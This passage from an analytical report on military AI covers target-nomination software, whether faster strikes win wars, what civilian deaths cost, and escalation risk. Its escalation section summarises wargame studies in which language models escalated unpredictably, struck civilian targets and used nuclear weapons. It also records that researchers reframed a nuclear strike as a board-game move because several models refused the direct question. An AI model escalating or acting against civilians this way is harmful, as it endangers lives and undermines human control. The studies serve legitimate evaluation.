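- what evidence the reviewers opened, how long they spent, and whether they used any source that the software had not;
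- the estimate of civilian deaths, the casualty threshold in force that day and who had set it;
- what the force later learned about who died and whether the target was what it had seemed.

Nominations that reviewers rejected belong in the file as well, since without them nobody can tell whether the reviewers were catching mistakes.

With these records, an investigator could separate the three causes of harm. If reviewers usually had good evidence and enough time, but civilians still died in large numbers beside genuine targets, the thresholds were the cause. If the software's nominations were wrong twice as often as the analysts', the software was adding to the harm, unless commanders had given it harder cases. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 5 percent rate of mistaken targets from a 10 percent rate requires about 430 strikes nominated by software and 430 nominated by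 analysts. The first day in Iran may have provided enough strikes, but Central Command would have to investigate nearly 900 of them instead of one.

Some of this information probably exists already. The US agency that then ran Maven's image analysis said in 2025 that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made by AI. If that label stayed attached to a target until the strike, the US military could no longer say it had no way of knowing whether AI was involved. For Lavender, the most useful document would be the accuracy check, with an explanation of how the Israeli military chose the sample and what it counted as correct.

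Armed forces have a fair reason to keep raw logs secret, because an enemy could learn from them how to avoid detection. Inspectors with security clearance could read the logs and publish only totals.

For Minab, the full Pentagon report and Maven's log for that target should show whether staff saw any warning and whether anyone opened a recent image. Pentagon officials intend to withhold the report until after the November 2026 midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A draft House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon's official position is that it is ongoing, so the 30 days would not yet have begun.

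## Whether faster targeting wins wars and what civilian deaths cost

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran struck targets far faster than in their earlier wars. Supporters of faster targeting say that it wins wars, and that a shorter war may kill fewer people overall. They can be right only if a faster force destroys things that a slower one would miss, and if losing those things pushes the enemy towards defeat or a settlement. There is good reason to believe that the first condition holds in some kinds of fighting, but the second is much harder to show.

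### What speed gains

Mobile missile launchers are the clearest case for faster targeting. Suppose half of an enemy's launchers drive away within 30 minutes of a drone spotting them, half of the rest leave in the next 30 minutes, and so on. If a strike lands t minutes after the sighting, counting both the decision and the weapon's flight, the chance that the launcher is still there is 2^(−t/30).

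| Time to decide | Flight time | Chance the launcher is still there |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 13% |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 40% |
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 49% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 71% |

In this invented example, cutting the decision from an hour to ten minutes roughly triples the hits, and software that gathers evidence and ranks weapons might do that without removing anyone's judgment. Cutting it further to one minute, which would leave almost no time for human review, adds nine hits per 100 launchers. Keeping an armed drone nearby adds 31 without shortening the review. The example favours review because the launchers stay fairly long. If half of them leave within five minutes, a force with a drone nearby finds only 13 percent still there after a ten-minute review, but 44 percent after a one-minute review.

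In an artillery duel, faster targeting helps only if return fire arrives before the enemy gun crew has fired and driven off. If the crew needs five minutes to do this and a shell takes one minute to arrive, a force must respond within four minutes to hit the crew. Cutting its response time from 20 minutes to ten would still be too slow.

A small advantage in such a duel also grows. In a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the First World War, each side loses guns in proportion to the number of enemy guns still firing. If A and B are the numbers of guns, and a and b are the rates at which one gun on each side destroys enemy guns, then aA² − bB² stays constant during the fight. If each side starts with 20 guns and the first destroys targets twice as fast, it will have about 14 left when the other has none. If both sides double their rates, the fight ends the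 same way in half the time. The model ignores reinforcements, crews that hide and shortages of shells.

Speed could also decide a short war if one side destroys what the other needs before the other can disperse or replace it. US forces struck 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, but those targets came from a long-standing list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The pace then eased, probably because commanders were saving scarce long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. It picked up again between days 7 and 10, when American aircraft could fly over much of Iran and drop cheaper bombs. Maven may have helped staff work through the list, but the pace also depended on the supply of missiles and the state of Iran's air defences, which faster target nominations would not have changed.

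### Whether more targets brought victory closer

Israel had already fought Iran for 12 days in June 2025. Its air force struck about 1,500 targets at 900 sites, including more than 20 missile bases, according to The Insider. CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?* judges that Israeli and US operations that year severely set back Iran's nuclear programme, a main objective of the campaign. This did not settle the conflict, and Israel and the US attacked again eight months later.

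The second, much larger campaign hit more than 11,000 targets in its first 29 days, according to Axios' *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran* (2026), which concluded that the campaign had largely succeeded militarily but had not achieved its strategic vision. The National (2026) reported that Iran had lost 130 of its 145 warships and support vessels by late April. Iran still had dhows that could lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, and speedboats that it could fill with explosives. Destroying 90 percent of a fleet does not restore a matching share of shipping, because shipowners who fear even a few mines will stay away.

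Iran had also found its own way to operate quickly. An analyst told The National that its forces were now confident in delegating target lists and firing decisions to the lowest possible level. If that is right, Iran gained speed by trusting junior people, and killing senior commanders may have slowed its forces less than the attackers hoped.

When American air power failed to reopen the strait, the United States blockaded Iran's oil exports. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) describes the blockade as a contest of endurance that Washington was badly placed to win, because Iran could hold out for at least 90 to 120 days, according to intelligence assessments. Iran's main weapon of disruption was the Shahed, a slow drone that costs about $35,000, so Iran could buy 100 of them for the price of one long-range American missile.

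Other assessments reach similar conclusions. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) found that US forces had degraded Iran's core military capabilities but had not fully achieved some stated objectives. In April, Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that he doubted either the 2025 or the 2026 operation had met its strategic goals. In July, Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) said that Washington's central objectives "have not materialized". CSIS, however, describes Iran as far weaker than before, and without air defences that could stop Israel from bombing it again. But the government that had killed thousands of protesters shortly before the war still appeared to have a firm hold on power.

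A slower campaign would not necessarily have done better. It might have left Iran with more missiles to fire at its neighbours, and perhaps no air campaign could have changed the government. But the war gives reason to distrust target counts as a measure of progress. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that associating operational success with the speed and scale of targeting leaves less room to deliberate. A high tempo may also use up the clearest military targets first. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* notes that as the war went on, the target list increasingly included sites with both military and civilian uses, for which proportionality is harder to judge.

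In Gaza, Israel set out to destroy Hamas and free the hostages taken on 7 October 2023. It killed most of Hamas's senior commanders, and the pressure may have made the group more willing to bargain. But Hamas still had armed men when the ceasefire began in October 2025, and it released the last living hostages in exchange for prisoners. That exchange followed two years of bombing and ground fighting, so nobody can say how much the rate of target nominations contributed to it.

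Ukraine offers better evidence than Iran for the value of faster targeting. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes autonomous drones and ground robots as a source of tactical advantage in Ukraine's defence. Russia uses such weapons too, and the war was continuing in mid-2026, more than four years after the full-scale invasion. But Ukraine's first aim is to survive as a state, and it can achieve that without winning. When a column is advancing on a town, each hour of delay gives the attacker ground, so faster strikes serve Ukraine's political aim much more directly than they served political aims in Iran.

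### Measuring what civilian deaths cost

Armies tend to bomb places where insurgents are already strong. If attacks rise afterwards, the bombing may have caused the rise, or planners may have chosen those places because they expected more attacks there.

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, avoided this problem by using the way hamlet security scores were rounded in the Vietnam War. A US military computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy into a score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), then rounded it to a whole number before printing it. Two hamlets that scored 2.49 and 2.51 were almost alike, but appeared as a 2 and a 3. Planners used the printed score as one factor in allocating air strikes, and hamlets just below a cutoff were significantly more likely to be hit.

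By comparing hamlets on either side of the cutoffs, Dell and Querubin estimated what happened when a place went from no bombing to the average amount:

| Outcome | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| The village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 percentage points |
| The Viet Cong's political branch was active | +25 points |
| The Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians | +9 points |
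| The local government collected taxes | −25 points |
| Residents had access to a primary school | −16 points |
| Residents took part in non-communist civic groups | −13 points |

The first effect is large, given that only 38 percent of the sample had a guerrilla squad. Dell and Querubin also checked a 1969 pilot in which the computer produced scores but nobody sent them out. Hamlets on either side of the cutoffs did not differ during the pilot, which is good evidence that the bombing caused the effects.

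Worse security after a raid lowered the hamlet's next quarterly score, which made another raid more likely. The scoring system therefore partly created the danger it measured, and a reviewer who looked only at the score could not have noticed. A modern system could create the same feedback loop if it counts anger after a strike as a sign that an area holds more militants.

The Vietnamese figures come from exceptionally heavy bombing, about 500 pounds of explosives per inhabitant of South Vietnam, including napalm and cluster bombs. One precise strike a month would presumably do less damage to a government's standing. The study also measures the effect of bombing as a whole, not the effect of each civilian death.

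Luke Condra and colleagues looked directly at civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. They matched Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence and estimated that a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to about six extra attacks over the next six weeks. Dell and Querubin report that the increase lasted up to six months in Afghanistan, and that Condra and colleagues found no such increase in Iraq. The effect of civilian deaths on later attacks therefore seems to depend heavily on the war.

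Civilian deaths can also reduce the information a force receives. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* uses declassified records of tips that Iraqis gave to Coalition forces. Tips fell after government forces killed civilians by mistake and rose after insurgents did so. Reviewers often rely on tips as the separate evidence they need to catch a mistaken nomination, so one wrong strike may make another more likely.

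Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in the Taliban's heartland. Asking directly about the Taliban was dangerous, so interviewers asked about four policy reforms instead. They told some men, chosen at random, that the Taliban endorsed a reform, told others that the NATO-led force did, and mentioned no endorsement to the rest. If men who heard that the Taliban backed a reform were more likely to agree with it than men who heard of no endorsement, that revealed support for the Taliban that they might not admit to.

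Thirty-seven percent of the men said that foreign forces had harmed them or their families in the past year, and 33 percent said the Taliban had. Men who reported harm by foreign forces tended to support the Taliban more and foreign forces less, while harm by the Taliban was not clearly linked to greater support for foreign forces. Lyall and colleagues estimate this asymmetry at 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.81, so the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

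The men were also poor judges of which side was killing more civilians. One estimate attributed 2,080 civilian deaths in 2010 to the Taliban and 440 to foreign forces. Yet the men rated the Taliban as taking precautions more often, with an average of 1.92 on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (always), compared with 0.56 for foreign forces. A foreign force that uses AI to halve its mistakes may get less credit than it expects.

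The force's response afterwards seemed to matter more. Men it had harmed and then approached, usually with a payment of around $2,500, were 0.91 standard deviations less pro-Taliban than men it had harmed and ignored. But the force approached only 16 percent of those it harmed and tended to avoid villages where it expected a fight, so the men it reached may have been easier to win over.

How much of this applies to a war between states depends on what the attacker needs from the people it bombs. American forces in Iran did not patrol villages or depend on farmers for tips, and Iran can conscript soldiers whether or not they are angry, so these effects are probably weaker there. They should be stronger in Gaza, where Israeli troops fought among civilians against a group that recruits locally. The findings on blame may apply to wars between states better than the findings on recruitment do.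 If Iranians judge foreigners as harshly as those Afghans did, even people who hate their government may turn against the country that bombed a school, though it would take a survey to establish this.

### A lawful strike during secret talks

A strike can also do harm when it kills the intended target. In an example War on the Rocks published in 2026, intelligence staff have found and positively identified a commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths. He is in a compound in a crowded district, and the expected civilian harm from a strike is within the limits. But the compound is close to a site of great cultural importance, and the commander is in talks with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire through a secret channel that took months to set up. A strike would almost certainly destroy that channel. Then the commander prepares to leave for an unknown destination.

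British targeting doctrine divides this decision between two advisers. The legal adviser considers the question "could we strike it in compliance with international law", and the policy adviser answers "should we?" In the example, the strike would be lawful. There is no fixed rule for answering the policy question, because a lawful strike may still split a coalition or anger a country whose support is needed for a peace deal.

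The second answer depends on how many lives the strike and a ceasefire would each save, and on how likely the talks are to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that killing the commander would save 30 lives, a ceasefire would save 1,000, and the strike would certainly end the talks. If the talks have a probability q of succeeding, the strike gives up an expected 1,000q lives, so it saves lives on balance only if q is below 3 percent. That threshold is lower if a deputy would soon replace him or the force would probably find him again, because killing him now would then save fewer lives.

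Data could help with parts of this. Records of earlier strikes might show how quickly armed groups replace their leaders, and counts of tips or surveys like the Afghan one could show how a district is likely to react. The chance that the talks succeed is much harder to estimate, because secret negotiations are few, differ greatly and often leave no public record. The negotiators would have the best estimate. Data cannot determine how many soldiers' lives a government should risk for a small chance of peace.

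The most important fact may never reach the targeting staff. If only a few diplomats know about the diplomatic channel, the commander's file will show a confirmed target and an acceptable casualty estimate, and any software that uses the file will rank him highly. Similarly, at Minab, an analyst had noted changes at the school in a system that was not linked to the target database. A government could let its negotiators place a hold on a name without giving the reason. Ministers could also decide in advance who may lift the hold, so that the staff need only one phone call when the man is about to leave.

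A War on the Rocks article suggests AI could help staff by finding precedents, flagging allies' sensitivities and presenting arguments against each proposed strike while they are still considering it. That seems feasible for concerns that somebody has written down. The article also acknowledges that questioning the software's reasoning may use up the time the software saves.

### Allies and voters

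War on the Rocks argues that restraint gives democracies a strategic advantage because it holds alliances together and keeps voters behind a war. This is plausible, but the article does not measure the effect. Breaking Defense describes European and Asian governments weighing the Iran war's cost to their economies, and Gulf states quietly asking how long the fighting would last. Those pressures came more from a closed strait and rising fuel prices than from civilian deaths, so careful targeting alone would not have removed them, though a shorter war might have.

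Voters object less to military AI than its critics might expect. In January 2026, before the Iran war, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Britain and Germany, to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. The lowest-rated use in every country was a defensive system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. People were more accepting of AI that finds targets for air strikes or suggests attacks during combat.

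The best predictor of support for military AI was whether people thought AI was good for society in general. A one-point rise on that scale went with a 0.45-point rise in support, compared with 0.17 points for a one-point rise in hawkishness. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions barely predicted support for the six uses taken together, but it did predict opposition to the autonomous system.

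So a government that keeps a person in the decision probably won't lose public consent just by using software like Maven. The survey did not cover what people would think after a strike on a school, or whether they would accept slower attacks to spare civilians. British ministers who want human involvement to be optional have some reason for caution, because the British public was the most sceptical of the nine surveyed on that point.

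### When restraint costs more

Restraint can endanger a commander's own troops and civilians elsewhere. Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, recalls that US commanders in Afghanistan and Iraq struggled for years over how much risk to accept for their own troops to protect civilians. In the example of the launcher in the warehouse, a strike before the workers go home would kill four people. If there is a 10 percent chance that the launcher will fire in the next two hours, and a salvo would kill ten people in the port, waiting saves those four but leads to one expected death in the port. If the launcher fires every hour, waiting leads to 20 deaths there. The commander still has to judge proportionality, but protecting the port is part of what the strike would gain.

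Some evidence suggests that brutality can suppress an insurgency. Dell and Querubin cite an earlier study in which Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with others it had not. The soldiers were often drunk and fired at random intervals, so he could treat the choice of village as close to random. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell substantially. This is a reason not to assume that civilian deaths always backfire. Indiscriminate shelling is still unlawful, though, and a drop in attacks from a village doesn't show that shelling brings lasting peace.

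War on the Rocks accepts that armies must match their rivals' capabilities and calls the argument from competition "not necessarily wrong" but incomplete. A faster campaign that ended a war two months early could save thousands of lives. But the campaign in Iran had not achieved its central aims after nearly five months, so a planner can't count those lives as saved before the war ends.

Speed is most valuable when the target will fire or leave within minutes, is plainly military, and directly threatens what the force is trying to protect. The force also needs enough weapons to use the time it saves. These conditions often hold when a Ukrainian battery faces an advancing column, but rarely when the target is a building such as the school in Minab, where an extra hour of checking would have done the campaign almost no harm.

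Restraint is most valuable when a force needs something from people the strike may alienate, such as information, bases or a ceasefire agreement. The hardest cases are those where speed also matters, such as when a commander is about to drive away from a compound. A force can then act quickly and with judgment only if someone has worked out beforehand how much any ceasefire talks matter and who may decide to end them.

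## Whether human judgment makes escalation less likely

Speed helps a force hit a launcher before it drives away, but it can also make a clash between two states harder to stop. Some people support human control mainly for this reason. They expect officers to recognise a false alarm or an enemy's attempt to back down, or just to take long enough over a decision for leaders to talk. Their opponents reply that frightened people escalate too, and that better information from machines could keep some of them calm.

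### How a clash can outrun its leaders

Suppose two navies send drone boats into the same strait and allow them to fire back when fired on. One boat's software misidentifies a flare as a missile launch, and the boat shoots. The other side's boats fire at it and at the boats nearby, which fire back. The first navy's commander orders his surviving boats to withdraw to show that he wants to stop. The enemy's software has no category for a peaceful withdrawal, so it registers the movement as a new formation and its boats keep shooting. By the time the two defence ministers speak, each has losses to avenge. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises fears of such conflicts, which some writers call "flash wars".

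How much damage this does depends on the rules that people on each side have written in advance for their machines. Suppose every response is 20 percent larger than the attack it answers, and leaders need 20 minutes to step in. If a response comes every ten minutes, the last one before they step in is 1.4 times the size of the first attack. If one comes every minute, the last is about 38 times the size. But if every response is 20 percent smaller than the attack it answers and one comes every minute, the last is only about 1 percent of the size of the first attack.

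A delay can also help without human judgment. In May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down by about 9 percent in minutes. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second halt in one futures market. Two navies have no equivalent of an exchange that can halt them both, but they could agree on a pause beforehand.

### Petrov's five missiles

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts how, in September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles at the Soviet Union. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported the warning as a false alarm and was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five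 missiles, and that ground radar had shown nothing.

He checked the warning against information the satellites could not provide. Reviewers often can't do this when they have only the file that produced a nomination. His doubt also made statistical sense. If a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, about 99 percent of alarms are false, even if the system never misses an attack. A programmer could have included that figure, and a rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, but only by anticipating the situation.

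Petrov's case shows that a person can stop a false warning from a machine, but not how often people would do so. Another officer might have reported an attack. Even then, Petrov's post carried no authority to launch anything, and the Soviet leaders might have doubted the report. The cases we can study are also biased, because if an officer had believed a false warning and this had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it. Five years after Petrov's decision, the crew of the Vincennes misjudged a climbing airliner even though their screens showed its correct altitude.

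### Games with people and early language models

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of the players' autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, where a side provokes more violence than it meant to. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. The signal is convincing because the driver can no longer swerve, but it fails if the other driver doesn't see it.

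RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. But it calls the work exploratory, and a single game can't show how often players with slower weapons would have escalated.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which language models ran the countries. Eight fictional nations, all controlled by the same model, chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear strike, over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military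 AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues.

Neither experiment compared the models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison, using 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised a US president during a crisis near Taiwan, and again after an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three versions of ChatGPT simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 chose 10 similarly often, and GPT-4o chose 9.

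The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, perhaps because protecting American lives came first among them. The models also did not reproduce differences between people. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did.

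Escalation can also mean a growing tolerance for civilian deaths. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall gave each type of strike a value for expected civilian casualties, and the average value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A commander who compared each proposal only with the previous one might not notice the drift. The benchmark compares models with each other, so it doesn't show whether a human staff would drift less.

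### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model crossed a nuclear threshold.

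| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

News coverage of the study used the figure of 95 percent in two different ways. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for games with nuclear threats, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses it for games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Both can be right, since each could have happened in 20 of the 21 games, which is 95 percent.

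None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. This fits the worry about leaders who run out of time, although Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different scenarios.

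Payne's game included accidents that occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one. Only that side learned that the change was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly presents these accidents as cases in which the models went further than their own reasoning called for. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a lower, though still extreme, action, and an accident raised it to that level.

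Single questions produce much lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 percent of answers (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM). Both of these models are Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of "no escalation" answers, at 58 percent, but also the highest share of nuclear use, at 1.9 percent.

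Part of the gap arises because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave each model many chances to escalate. If the turns were independent, a model that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 15 percent of decisions would do so at least once in about 93 percent of 16-turn games. That could account for the frequent threats, but not for the frequent use of nuclear weapons, because a model that used them in 1.9 percent of turns would do so in only about 26 percent of games.

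The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of questions. A busy staff that consults a model only once may therefore get a recommendation that the model would not repeat. The answers varied with the country being advised, too. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate.

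### Whether the model or the game escalates

Rivera and colleagues warned that their prompts probably affected the results, and later work supports this. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) placed AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave that country the goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's picked from a list, so they can't say which difference explains the contrast with his results.

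Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame the training data, which they say contain far more writing about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, provides evidence that goals alone do not explain escalation, because different models given the same instructions behaved differently. Touchent told nine models that their leaders expected them to win and gave them the chance to destroy an opponent who could not retaliate. When their side was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

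The wording of the prompt still affected how often a model launched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of those runs, but in 93 percent when Touchent told it to write out all its reasoning in English, and in 37 percent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model's behaviour in such a game may therefore not reliably predict what it would recommend in a real crisis.

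In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used this sensitivity to reduce escalation. They partly repeated Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking it to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but results from one model are weak evidence for that. Their score also measures only restraint, so a model could do well on it while letting an invader take the whole country.

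### People escalate too

Human judgment does not always prevent escalation. Europe's governments went to war in 1914 without software speeding up their decisions. In 1983, the year of Petrov's decision, American officials played a wargame called Proud Prophet that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). The result helped persuade Washington that it could not count on controlling a nuclear war. In CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most participants felt a pull to escalate as a conflict threatened to become a regional war, although they expected to gain little by it.

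Some evidence favours human judgment. Lamparth and colleagues cite John Emery's research on early US attempts to replace human players in wargames with computer models, which made play more "rational" but led to more use of nuclear weapons. Emery attributes this to computers' lack of moral values and empathy. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at Princeton, suggests in Jacobs's article that AI models may not understand "stakes" as people do. Human players know that nobody will die in a wargame, so wargames can't fully test this explanation. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that few studies have systematically compared models and people in realistic crises.

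AI players do not always escalate to all-out war, either. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes another set of simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and aimed at military operations, and most crises ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

### How machines might calm a crisis

An early warning system that combined more sensors might have distinguished sunlight on clouds from a missile launch, so Petrov would not have had to judge the alarm. Chatham House argues that AI could recognise an attack faster, giving leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, write that AI could strengthen deterrence in space by improving threat assessment in a crisis. Both arguments depend on leaders using the extra time to think. If leaders launch sooner instead, a faster warning makes a false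 alarm more dangerous.

Losing a machine may also create less pressure for revenge than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. By contrast, the United States struck targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024 after a drone killed three Americans. Two cases under different presidents are weak evidence, but the reasoning is plausible.

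An enemy can follow the same reasoning and shoot at drones more freely. If using drones halves the chance that an incident leads to retaliation but triples the number of incidents, retaliation becomes 50 percent more common. RAND also found that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones, which fits Lindsay's argument about states that risk their soldiers.

### What governments have promised

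In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all made such a commitment in some form. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, are not on their list. In December 2026 Scale AI still counted seven states with such a commitment.

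The US and Chinese statement was not a treaty and set up no inspections, so neither country can check what software the other uses. It also covers only the final decision. If a program reports five incoming missiles and recommends one of three responses, and the president has six minutes to decide, he can keep the promise while relying on the program for everything he knows about the attack. Zhao thinks very short timelines would give planners more reason to depend on AI. The promise also leaves out conventional weapons, such as the drone boats in the strait, which could start the crisis.

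### An experiment to separate judgment from delay

None of these studies shows whether human judgment itself prevents escalation or whether people help mainly by being slow. An experiment could separate the two by putting officers alone, officers with an AI adviser, and an AI alone through the same simulated crises against a scripted opponent. Half the games in each group would allow two minutes per move, and the other half would require an hour's wait before each move, even for the AI, while new reports arrived. Some games would start with a false alarm and others with a real attack, and in some the opponent would try to back down halfway through.

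The organisers would count how often each group answered a false alarm with force, how often it kept attacking an opponent who was backing down, and how often it failed to respond to a real attack. If officers with an hour did better than an AI with an hour, their judgment would explain the difference. If the two did equally well, a compulsory pause might prevent escalation as well as human approval does. If officers with two minutes did no better than the AI, requiring their approval during a missile alert would add little. If officers made many more mistakes with the adviser than without it, a promise of human control would need to cover the advice as well as the decision.

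Every group would need the same stated goal, and the organisers should repeat the experiment with a different goal, since League and Dawson's results may have depended on the one they used. The organisers would need about 80 games in each of the six groups to tell a 20 percent rate of mistaken attacks from a 40 percent rate. The games without officers would be easy to run, but the four groups with officers would require about 320 teams, nearly seven times as many as Lamparth and colleagues assembled.

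## What planners must decide before deployment

Planners who want to field a targeting system next year can't wait for the missing experiments. They must settle who decides what before the first target nomination arrives, because the easiest change to make under fire is to skip a check. American planners start from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which restricts them less than officials sometimes suggest.

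### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current policy, requires that a weapon's design leave its users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. An officer can therefore exercise the required judgment when she writes the orders for a mission, without approving each target.

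NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require this, and it explains how the department can approve autonomous weapons. When the text was released, Breaking Defense quoted an assurance that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

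Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask the operator for more input. They also look at the test results, the legal review, the training and the plan for monitoring the weapon in use. If the algorithm, the targets, the environment or the enemy's expected countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

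Semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator picks the targets, do not need this senior review. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The 2026 defence act requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

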